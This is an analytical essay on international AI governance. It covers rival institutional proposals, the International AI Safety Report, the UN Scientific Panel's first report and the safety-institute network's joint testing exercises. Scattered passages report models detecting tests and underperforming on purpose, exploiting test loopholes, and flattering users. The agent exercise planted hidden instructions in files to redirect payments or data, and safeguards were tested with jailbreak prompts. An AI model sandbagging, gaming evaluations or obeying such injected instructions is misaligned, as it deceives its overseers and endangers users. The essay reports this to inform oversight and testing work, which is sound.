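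The paper compares three groups of countries that could work on standards for advanced AI. The criteria are responsiveness (whether the group can keep up with the technology), legitimacy (whether those affected will trust the result) and expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced AI |
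| The United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad membership like that of the existing joint committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The institutes would have the most influence in the Seoul group, where they could agree common standards through the Network. All three groups could operate at once, and the institutes would provide continuity between them.

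It is odd to give safety thresholds to the group with the lowest legitimacy. The paper's reason is that they depend on "the risk appetite and values of like-minded actors", so countries with similar values will agree on them sooner. That is probably true, but if thresholds depend on values, setting them requires political judgement as well as measurement. A layered scheme would leave that judgement to governments. Under this proposal, the same institutes would help with both the measurement and the political judgement on behalf of a few mostly wealthy countries, while the models they judged safe enough could be used everywhere.

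### A network with deliberate overlap

Researchers at the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels disagree that the system needs a tidier design. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "network of networks", modelled on the internet, in which many bodies work on the same problems. When one internet route fails, data can reach its destination by another. Likewise, if several groups of governments work on AI safety, one can continue when another runs into a political dispute. Duplicate efforts also serve as experiments, since some will succeed and others will fail.

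Their main example is a series of initiatives that began in the G7, where Japan proposed in 2016 that digital ministers study AI. The project passed to the OECD, whose members adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies drew on those principles for its own declaration. Meanwhile, Canada and France used their G7 presidencies to launch the Global Partnership on AI, which they first conceived as an IPCC for AI. It opened in 2020 with 15 members and brought experts and officials together to put the OECD principles into practice. In 2024 it joined with the OECD, so a body first planned as an assessment panel became part of an organisation that sets norms.

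The Hiroshima Process spread in a similar way. American officials obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, and the G7 used them as a basis for its principles and code of conduct. The OECD then developed the reporting framework, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group of supporters. Kerry and colleagues argued that small groups of similar countries can act quickly and that others can join later. They accepted that the G7 is narrow and wealthy, and called for much wider participation.

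Kerry and colleagues argued mainly against a central regulator for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea suggested by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the heads of OpenAI. A layered system need not be centralised, however. Ho and colleagues proposed four institutions, and Pouget and colleagues wanted two separate reports. They disagree with Kerry and colleagues about whether each body should keep to its own function. In a network, whichever group can perform a function soonest takes it on, even if another group already performs it.

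Kerry and colleagues acknowledged that the internet's open design also helped harmful material to spread, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. Overlapping AI bodies could likewise repeat each other's mistakes. Their failures would be useful as experiments only if someone compared the results, and the proposal does not give that task to anyone in particular.

The non-profit Partnership on AI and Microsoft later published *Decoding AI Governance*, which offers two tools that may help with part of this problem. The first, a "stack", sorts AI governance documents by level of detail, with international declarations at the top, laws in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. These levels do not correspond to separate bodies for assessment, testing and norm-setting. The second, a "map", plots the documents by subject, such as transparency or safety, to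 reveal gaps and duplication.

The remaining tool, "anchors and hooks", traces the links between documents. An anchor is a text on which others build, and a hook connects it to another subject or level. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) gives the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process as an example of both. The framework is an anchor for documents on identifying and managing risk, and a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. If the links are clear, governments can keep different rules without making companies repeat work. Partnership on AI did not try to settle which texts should be anchors, since different users may start from different ones.

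The stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. At a meeting on the tools in April 2026, officials and experts regarded some fragmentation as a natural result of AI's rapid development. Some also complained that companies and public bodies were putting effort into reconciling overlapping requirements instead of improving safety practices, and that small organisations suffered most. Tanner and colleagues record a request that the tools not assume fixed roles, because a safety institute might move from looking out for new risks to enforcing rules.

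One participant's reason for keeping some distinctions was that computer systems exchanging data need common technical formats, while countries' laws only need to be compatible and can reflect different policies. Confusing the two could make a disputed political choice look like a technical necessity. That risk exists in a network as much as in a layered system, and the confusion may be harder to spot when the same people work on both questions.

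### Where the proposals agree

| Proposal | Assessment | Testing | Norm-setting | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Commission on Frontier AI | Safety Project for research; Governance Organization for possible compliance checks | Governance Organization | How to secure access to companies' models |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Scientific panel | No body at present; perhaps a future agency | Policy dialogue, with a standards exchange for technical terms and gaps | Testing of models |
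| Pouget and colleagues | A UN report and an independent annual report | Safety institutes as a source of data | Outside the proposal | How governments should act on the reports |
| Morse and colleagues | Expert committee and working groups, with a council of states | Safety institutes as a source of expertise | Outside the proposal, apart from possible risk thresholds | Who would adopt or enforce thresholds |
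| *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* | Outside the proposal | Safety institutes | Safety institutes with other governments and standards bodies | Who would check the institutes' judgement |
| Kerry and colleagues | Several expert groups | Safety institutes and company consortia | G7, OECD, UN, standards bodies and others | Who would compare results and resolve conflicts |

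In all four proposals that design a scientific body, experts would draft its findings from existing research. The proposals differ on how far governments should be involved. The UN's advisers wanted the body to reach its conclusions independently, while Morse and colleagues would let governments rewrite them by a two-thirds vote. Pouget and colleagues would have two reports, one produced independently and one with government involvement.

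This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of the plans. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote all four except the UN advisers' report, and Bengio was among Ho's co-authors before he chaired the Safety Report. AI companies have ties to both sides of the argument about overlap. Google DeepMind and OpenAI employed several of Ho's co-authors, and Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its findings.

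There is much less agreement about testing. In most plans, safety institutes contribute data or expertise to another body's work, and no existing international body would have the power to make a company hand over a model. The only proposed bodies that might check compliance are Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization and the agency that the UN's advisers decided not to recommend. Until such a body exists, international testers will depend on companies' consent or on the legal powers of individual governments.

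None of the proposals would create a separate body to recommend how much risk people should accept, as the International Commission on Radiological Protection does for radiation. Morse and colleagues would let a scientific working group suggest thresholds, and the paper on standards would let safety institutes help set them. The UN's advisers listed risk thresholds as an early topic for the policy dialogue, where governments could discuss them but would have no procedure for adopting them.

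## Do the scientific panels keep to assessing evidence?

Pouget and colleagues wanted two scientific reports on AI, one by independent academics and one by the UN with governments closely involved. Two reports have existed since July 2026, the Safety Report and the UN Panel's, but experts control the text of both. Neither report may recommend policies. The Safety Report seems to have kept to this rule more closely than the UN Panel's first report, which contains several passages that are hard to distinguish from advice.

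### How the Safety Report works

At Bletchley, governments asked for a synthesis of existing research, which is purely assessment. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the heads of its chapters. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to the advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to civil society groups and companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, so they could comment on an assessment of their own products.

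Government-nominated advisers gave what Bengio and colleagues call "technical feedback only", and the writers decided which comments to use. An adviser could therefore point out an error or a missing study, but could not remove a finding disliked by the government that nominated them.

Governments that cannot change a text also have less reason to defend it. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The 29 countries it lists as having nominated advisers include China but not the United States, which backed the project in 2023.

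The edition opens with forewords by Bengio, a British minister and an Indian minister. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, called fair access to computing power and data "essential". That is a policy position, but it appears under a politician's name and outside the assessment, which is probably the best place for it.

The secretariat is a more awkward case because UK AISI, a testing body, helps to run the assessment, and the writers may have to weigh UK AISI's experiments against other people's. Nine of the secretariat's 14 listed members work for UK AISI and five for Mila, which Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. UK AISI's staff do not control the text, but they could still influence it in small ways, for example by suggesting experts or setting deadlines.

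The contents give little sign of favouritism. Bengio and colleagues wrote that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A testing institute that wanted to advertise its work is unlikely to have chosen this conclusion, though it might also use the finding to ask for more money.

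### What the 2026 edition covers

The second edition has three parts, on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Bengio narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable models. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. He made the change partly to complement the UN Panel's work.

The assessment's scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 draw on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They range from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration, which could happen if AI speeds up AI research. The OECD therefore supplied evidence for the assessment, although it would set norms in a layered system.

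The International AI Safety Report 2026 counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most risk management measures were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. The report described safeguards and their weaknesses without recommending that other governments pass similar laws.

They had also published two shorter updates between the editions, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November 2025 on technical safeguards and risk management. Like the full editions, the updates had no official recipient with a duty to respond. Ministers planned to showcase the 2026 edition at the New Delhi summit, but no rule obliged the governments there to discuss it.

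### The UN Panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly set out the UN Panel's work in the first three paragraphs of its 2025 resolution. In paragraph 1, it asks for scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel produces one summary report a year, which must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. It can add thematic briefs on narrower subjects when it thinks them necessary, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

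Under paragraph 2, candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures or say what should happen when a member has a conflict of interest.

Under paragraph 3, on selection, the Secretary-General had to consider expertise, discipline, geography, gender and countries' different levels of technological development. UN employees could not serve.

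The mandate gives the Panel only one function but a very broad subject. Because the resolution excludes military matters, the Panel left autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks out of its first report. This boundary is hard to apply, since a model that could help a terrorist make a virus could also help an army do so.

Governments cannot edit the Panel's reports, but they decide whether the Panel continues. The resolution allows the General Assembly to reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session beginning in September 2027. The first members' terms run until February 2029.

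### A vote on the members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Panel. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 of the Secretary-General's nominees on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. China, Russia and most of America's allies voted in favour.

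The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying "to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes Lauren Lovelace of the US mission as saying that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

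The UN Panel has no power to regulate, so this objection does not fit its mandate well. It makes more sense as a worry about the Panel's later influence, since governments without their own experts may base their rules on its reports. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless serve on the Panel, the most the resolution allows from any country.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee. Its delegate alleged that the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject the Russian nominee alone. The British delegate voted in favour but urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

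### What the first report found on testing and governance

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

In the full text, published by the United Nations, the members argue that outsiders know too little about the leading models. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Medicines and aircraft undergo independent checks, but the safety of AI depends largely on "developer goodwill".

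Better access would solve only part of the problem. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or score so highly that the test can no longer separate good models from better ones. Some models detect when they are being tested and may perform worse on purpose. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision, can also interact with each other in ways that a test of one agent would miss. The members concluded that testers must examine the whole system as people use it, including its tools and surroundings.

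The members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes. Most operate within companies, and few include a way to measure whether they work. The members could not yet draw confident conclusions about how effective these instruments are. They also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.

The UN Panel stayed within its function on testing, at least. It ran no experiments for this work, and its charts of AI progress come from outside research groups, mainly Epoch AI and METR.

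### Where findings turn into advice

The members were less careful when they wrote about policy. Several passages contain a judgement about what governments should do, although none is a numbered recommendation.

| Subject | What the members wrote | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| Online persuasion | The "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that target and amplify it | This problem should come before others |
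| Children | A ban on all use of generative AI by minors would block beneficial uses and fail to protect adults, so companies need legal incentives to build safer systems | Regulating companies is better than excluding children |
| Choice of instruments | A "balanced approach" would combine binding laws with voluntary codes and standards | Voluntary measures alone are not enough |
| Talks between companies, states and scientists | A UN platform is "one promising option" for continuous discussion | The UN should perhaps have a larger role |

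Some advice of this kind amounts to a claim about cause and effect. For example, the members wrote that liability rules need to identify who controls an AI agent. That is almost certainly true if governments want someone to pay when an agent causes harm, and a government with a different aim can ignore it. The IPCC's report on 1.5°C likewise tied emission cuts to a temperature limit that states had already named.

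The sentence on persuasion is different. Research can show that design choices spread more falsehood than individual posts do, but calling this problem "most urgent" ranks it above all others. Ressa herself called the sentence the report's "strongest directional claim". The passage on children mixes evidence with value judgement. Evidence can show whether a ban would block useful medical or educational tools, but people may still disagree about whether to accept that loss.

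The body's praise for a UN platform raises a different concern, because the UN created the body and UN staff run its secretariat. Its members did list other venues, including the AI summits, the OECD and the Network, but judged each "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

It was harder for the UN Panel than for the IPCC to keep to assessing evidence. States have agreed on a temperature limit against which scientists can measure policies, but they have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI. An assessor who wants to be useful must therefore assume a goal, and readers may mistake that assumption for a recommendation.

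### Why the co-chairs refused to recommend policies

At the launch, according to the UN's transcript, an Al Jazeera reporter asked the co-chairs why the UN Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa said that avoiding them made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She added that governments would do the prescribing at the Global Dialogue the following week, although that forum has no regulatory powers.

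An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had described climate science for decades without securing enough action. Bengio answered that scientists can investigate what is happening, while people in different countries may want different things, and that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the example of political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen this happen had advised the Panel to keep the science cleanly separate from policy.

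The UN Panel therefore departs from the IPCC's procedure on purpose. Its members wrote their summary alone, and governments had no vote on it.

The co-chairs found the rule difficult to follow in conversation. A reporter from Rappler, the news organisation Ressa co-founded, asked what would fill the gaps in the evidence. Bengio replied, "You're asking for a recommendation," then said that more investment was needed in research outside the companies. Ressa called for independent access to data on how AI behaves in use, common standards for reporting its environmental effects, and more capacity to measure both. At another point she said she was not speaking as a chair. Bengio noted that both take part in policy debates outside the Panel.

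Scientists keep their political rights when they join an assessment, and these comments were fairly mild. But the public may not notice when a chair switches from assessing evidence to giving political opinions during a press conference. The problem will be worse when Bengio or Ressa supports a particular law, because opponents can use the chair's opinion to attack the report.

### Disagreements and interests

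A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the UN Panel had not shown how it protects its independence. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found no published method for reaching conclusions when members disagree and no public declarations of members' interests. The Panel's report names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

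Their complaint about disagreement is strong, because the members say their mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. Ressa's account of the drafting supports the complaint. She told reporters that contested findings had needed the most negotiation, and that the published text was "the minimum we all agree on". Such a text doesn't show how many members wanted a stronger or weaker warning.

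The report shows where studies conflict, but not where the members disagree with one another. For example, it reports both an American finding that employment fell by about 15 per cent, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the members criticise companies for testing their own models but then rely on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". That phrase covers sources of quite different quality, since a company's own score deserves more suspicion than a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests models. The members could have answered most of the objection by marking which results came from companies.

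Tucker and colleagues criticised the report for giving catastrophic risks from advanced AI more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis they thought reflected the research interests of its most prominent members. They also wanted more on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's regulations on algorithms. The report has long passages on children, languages and human rights, so the imbalance is debatable. But without a published method for choosing topics, outsiders cannot check how the members chose them.

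Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether states could filter the UN Panel's reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* had already answered this before the Panel's report appeared, stating that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The report adds that three staff who helped with editing and drafting answered to the Panel on content, while the United Nations University managed them administratively.

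The same page presents disclosure of interests as the main safeguard for impartiality but does not explain who reviews the disclosures or when a member must step aside. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues preferred full publication, a conflicts committee and pooled funding, so that no donor could link its money to a particular report.

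In its *EU Statement* (2026), delivered on 19 June, the European Union asked the co-chairs how they handled conflicts of interest, given members' ties to technology companies, AI laboratories and national institutes. It also asked how they would settle scientific disagreements and show them in the report. The report, published 12 days later, did not explain either.

The pressure increased in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties explain why private disclosure was unlikely to satisfy critics for long, although they do not show that any member changed a finding.

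### A definition with political consequences

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, compared the report's definition of AI with earlier official definitions and found a political choice in it. In 2019, OECD members defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but in 2023 they changed this phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU's AI Act adopted the newer phrase but kept the idea that someone had "designed" the system to operate with some autonomy. The UN Panel's definition, in which AI systems "perceive, learn and act", includes neither designers nor objectives.

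The members wrote, for instance, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. Salvaggio wrote instead that companies trained models in ways that strengthened this habit, and executives then released them. If something goes wrong, a court or regulator can tell whom to question from Salvaggio's wording but not from the members'. Salvaggio suggested following the example of climate scientists who routinely attribute global warming to human activity.

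This criticism does not fit the whole report. Elsewhere the members wrote that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. Salvaggio quoted the second point with approval but thought much of the report undermined it. At the launch, Bengio also told reporters that humans develop AI "under societal rules and incentives".

Part of the dispute is about facts. Salvaggio attributes a model's lying to its training data, its optimisation and the prompt. Bengio has focused on behaviour that designers did not want or foresee. These views are compatible, since a company can cause behaviour it did not intend, but they lead to a focus on different remedies. A definition that mentioned both the system's behaviour and the people who built it would have avoided most of the argument.

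### How close should the Panel be to governments?

Tucker and colleagues want more protection from states, but Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in June 2026 that too much distance from governments could make the UN Panel irrelevant. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. During the talks that created the Panel, those countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and to play a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

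The two sides agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance. Oweke doubted this had worked, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the procedures open. At the IPCC and IPBES, all member governments meet to decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, but the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to devise and apply these rules themselves. Members must do this while also writing reports, although they work mostly online and most have little experience of UN politics.

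Governments had also tried to keep UN agencies from steering the Panel, because the agencies compete for mandates and money. Oweke recalled that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies. Tucker and colleagues object to this arrangement because the office has its own policy work.

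Oweke thinks thematic briefs are a particular risk because they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The first appeared in September 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of a security breach by AI agents that summer. Governments may also influence the choice of subjects. In June, the EU suggested nine topics for briefs. Two of them, children and the environment, also appear in the panel members' own plans, though the members might have chosen such obvious subjects anyway. The members wrote that they were ready to take on new tasks "as set by Member States", which is in tension with their freedom to choose subjects.

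Oweke is right that keeping governments at a distance has a drawback, but the climate precedent only weakly supports involving them more closely. Governments approved the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C, yet four of them still refused to welcome the report. The UN Panel could gain much of the benefit without giving states a vote, for example by publishing its drafts, inviting governments' comments and explaining why it rejects any of them.

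### Two assessments with one chair

Bengio has final responsibility for the Safety Report's text, but he co-chairs the UN Panel with Ressa and needs broad agreement there. The Panel's scope is also broader, covering benefits, human rights, education and development as well as the risks of advanced models.

Sharing people has practical advantages. The UN Panel had only a few months to produce a report, and Bengio already knew how to organise an international synthesis. People who know both plans can also help avoid duplication. Few researchers have both the expertise in advanced AI and the standing to lead such a project, so some overlap in personnel was probably unavoidable.

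A minister who finds the same conclusion in both reports may think that two groups reached it independently, when the UN Panel partly took it from the 2026 Safety Report. The Panel's report cites the Safety Report at least six times and lists it twice in the bibliography, under separate numbers. These citations support some of the Panel's main claims about governance, including that safety depends on companies' goodwill and that existing instruments are fragmented. Both reports also use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding before the evidence is complete.

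This makes the pair a weaker check on error than the climate groups that calculate global temperature separately. If Bengio and colleagues had overestimated or underestimated the danger of losing control of AI, the UN Panel could repeat the mistake in its own report and give it the authority of a second body. Bengio also has his own position to defend as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit trying to develop safer AI. Ressa and the other 38 members can challenge him, but readers cannot see whether they did because the UN Panel does not publish its disagreements.

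Replacing Bengio in one of the posts would help only a little, because Ludermir and Schölkopf also work on both reports and both draw on the same literature. The UN Panel could more usefully cite the original studies behind the Safety Report's claims, assess them afresh, and state where its conclusions differ from the report's.

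## Do the safety institutes keep to testing?

When the safety institutes work together in the Network, they keep to testing, and since December 2025 they have concentrated on methods for measuring what AI models can do. Individually, they do much more. The American institute has orders to oppose foreign regulation of American technology, and the European one belongs to a regulator that can fine AI companies.

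### From "safety" to "measurement"

The Network's founders gave it a wide remit. In a mission statement issued in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, its members described themselves as "technical organisations" that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They planned to advance research on risks, build common practices for testing, find shared ways to interpret the results, and give countries at every level of development access to information and tools. Each of the four plans was qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the members committed themselves to little.

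The launch also went beyond testing. In a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, and a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described the Network as a gathering of different bodies with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They recommended a secretariat and tiers of membership, which might have let Chinese researchers or university centres take part as associates or observers. The Network still has its original ten members. The UK became its coordinator when the Network changed its name in December 2025, and does part of what a secretariat would do.

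The UK government presented the new name as a renewed commitment to the science of measurement, which it said would build public trust and so help people adopt AI. The trade news service MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year, while Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept it.

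The members gained a mandate that fits the layered scheme better, because measurement is a tester's job. They also kept the United States in the Network while it was rejecting other international bodies. Within weeks of hosting the Network in San Diego, the Trump administration ordered US withdrawal from the IPCC and the UN climate convention, and it then voted against the UN Panel. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI, the US member, takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

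Most importantly, the institutes dropped their plan to interpret test results together. A test may show that a model solves 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but a minister wants to know whether that is dangerous. In 2024 the institutes planned to develop a common approach to that question, but the guidance they published in 2026 does not cover it. This would matter less if the Network had to pass its results to the Safety Report or the UN Panel, whose experts could interpret them, but its founding statement names no recipient.

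### Three joint tests

The Network's members have run three joint exercises, each larger than the one before.

| First published | Participants | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | Llama-3.1 405B | Fourteen, in one of the three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual questions |
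| February 2025 | All members except the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Ten | Harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards |
| July 2025 | All members except the United States | Four under test and two as judges, all anonymous | Nine, in one of the two strands | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking |

The pilot's most useful result was an accidental finding that a model's score can depend on the software used to test it. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports that three institutes gave Meta's Llama model the same primary-school arithmetic problems, with eight worked examples. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, while the Americans got 96.4 and the British 94.8. The teams compared their code and records and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and cut off its reasoning at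 different lengths. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

On the reading test, which included questions with no answer in the text, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their wording. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. A government that received only one of these scores could easily misjudge the model.

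Only the Americans ran the multilingual test. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were in English whichever language was being tested, which may have contributed to the gap.

Singapore led the second exercise with Japan and the UK (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The full report followed in January 2026. The institutes translated more than 6,000 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and kept the English originals for comparison (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into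 ignoring its safeguards). A third model marked the answers, and speakers of each language checked its marking.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They worked best on intellectual property and worst on jailbreaking. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Farsi, Japanese and Korean, they tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. An automatic marker trained mostly on English might misread either kind of answer, and Vij and colleagues concluded that people still needed to check the marking. The results came from a single run in each language, and most languages had only a few human reviewers.

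The third exercise tested AI agents. One strand, led by Singapore, gave agents about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, such as programs for sending email or transferring money. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could cause harm that nobody intended, for example by posting a list of tweets when one of them included a password.

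About 40 per cent of the agents' responses in English passed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. Pass rates in the earlier exercise on conversation had reached 99 per cent. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task and, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. The pass rate therefore reflects both competence and safety, and a failure rate of 60 per cent does not mean that the agents did harm 60 per cent of the time.

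The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers. Singapore and South Korea later ran a follow-up on innocent tasks that involve private data. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* explains that the third exercise had shown how hard such tasks are for agents.

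The UK led the strand on hacking, working with Australia and the EU AI Office. They tested two open models on puzzles from two public collections, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output reduced one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. The agents also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the test setup may have caused some of those failures.

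None of the three exercises helps a buyer or a regulator choose between models. Readers know which two models were tested in the second exercise but not which model got which scores, and they aren't told which models were tested in the third. Seah and colleagues state that results and capabilities were "not the primary focus". The exercises improved testing methods, and the pilot in particular provided strong evidence that those methods needed improvement.

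### A manual for evaluators

In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, estimate uncertainty, and write their main findings in language a policymaker can follow. They could not agree on how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or on how flexible a standard report template should be. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists a dispute over "risk models", theories of how the ability under test could lead to harm. A score is hard to interpret without such a theory, but some participants pointed out that many evaluations measure performance without assessing risk.

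The fuller guidance followed in July, when the Network (now NAAIMES) met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software marks a model's answers. It is meant for independent evaluators who work for governments and businesses and use tests that someone else designed.

An evaluator first sets the purpose, such as comparing models or judging the risk of cyberattacks, and then defines exactly what to measure, for example the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Next, the evaluator chooses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Evaluators should check that it is neither too easy for the best models nor likely to be in their training data. They should also compare the software's marking with human marking on a sample of answers. The guidance warns that automation tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

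One passage deals with the problem the pilot uncovered. Evaluators should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria, but may sometimes give the models different instructions. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, wording that suits one model may hide the ability of another. Evaluators should record every change they make during elicitation, the search for instructions and settings that bring out a model's full ability.

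This advice is sensible, but it leaves out the hardest and most important tests. NAAIMES excludes AI agents, attacks on safeguards, models' tendency to behave in certain ways, and studies of how much AI helps people with a task. Its advice therefore doesn't explain how to repeat the UK institute's experiment on novices who wrote virus protocols. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

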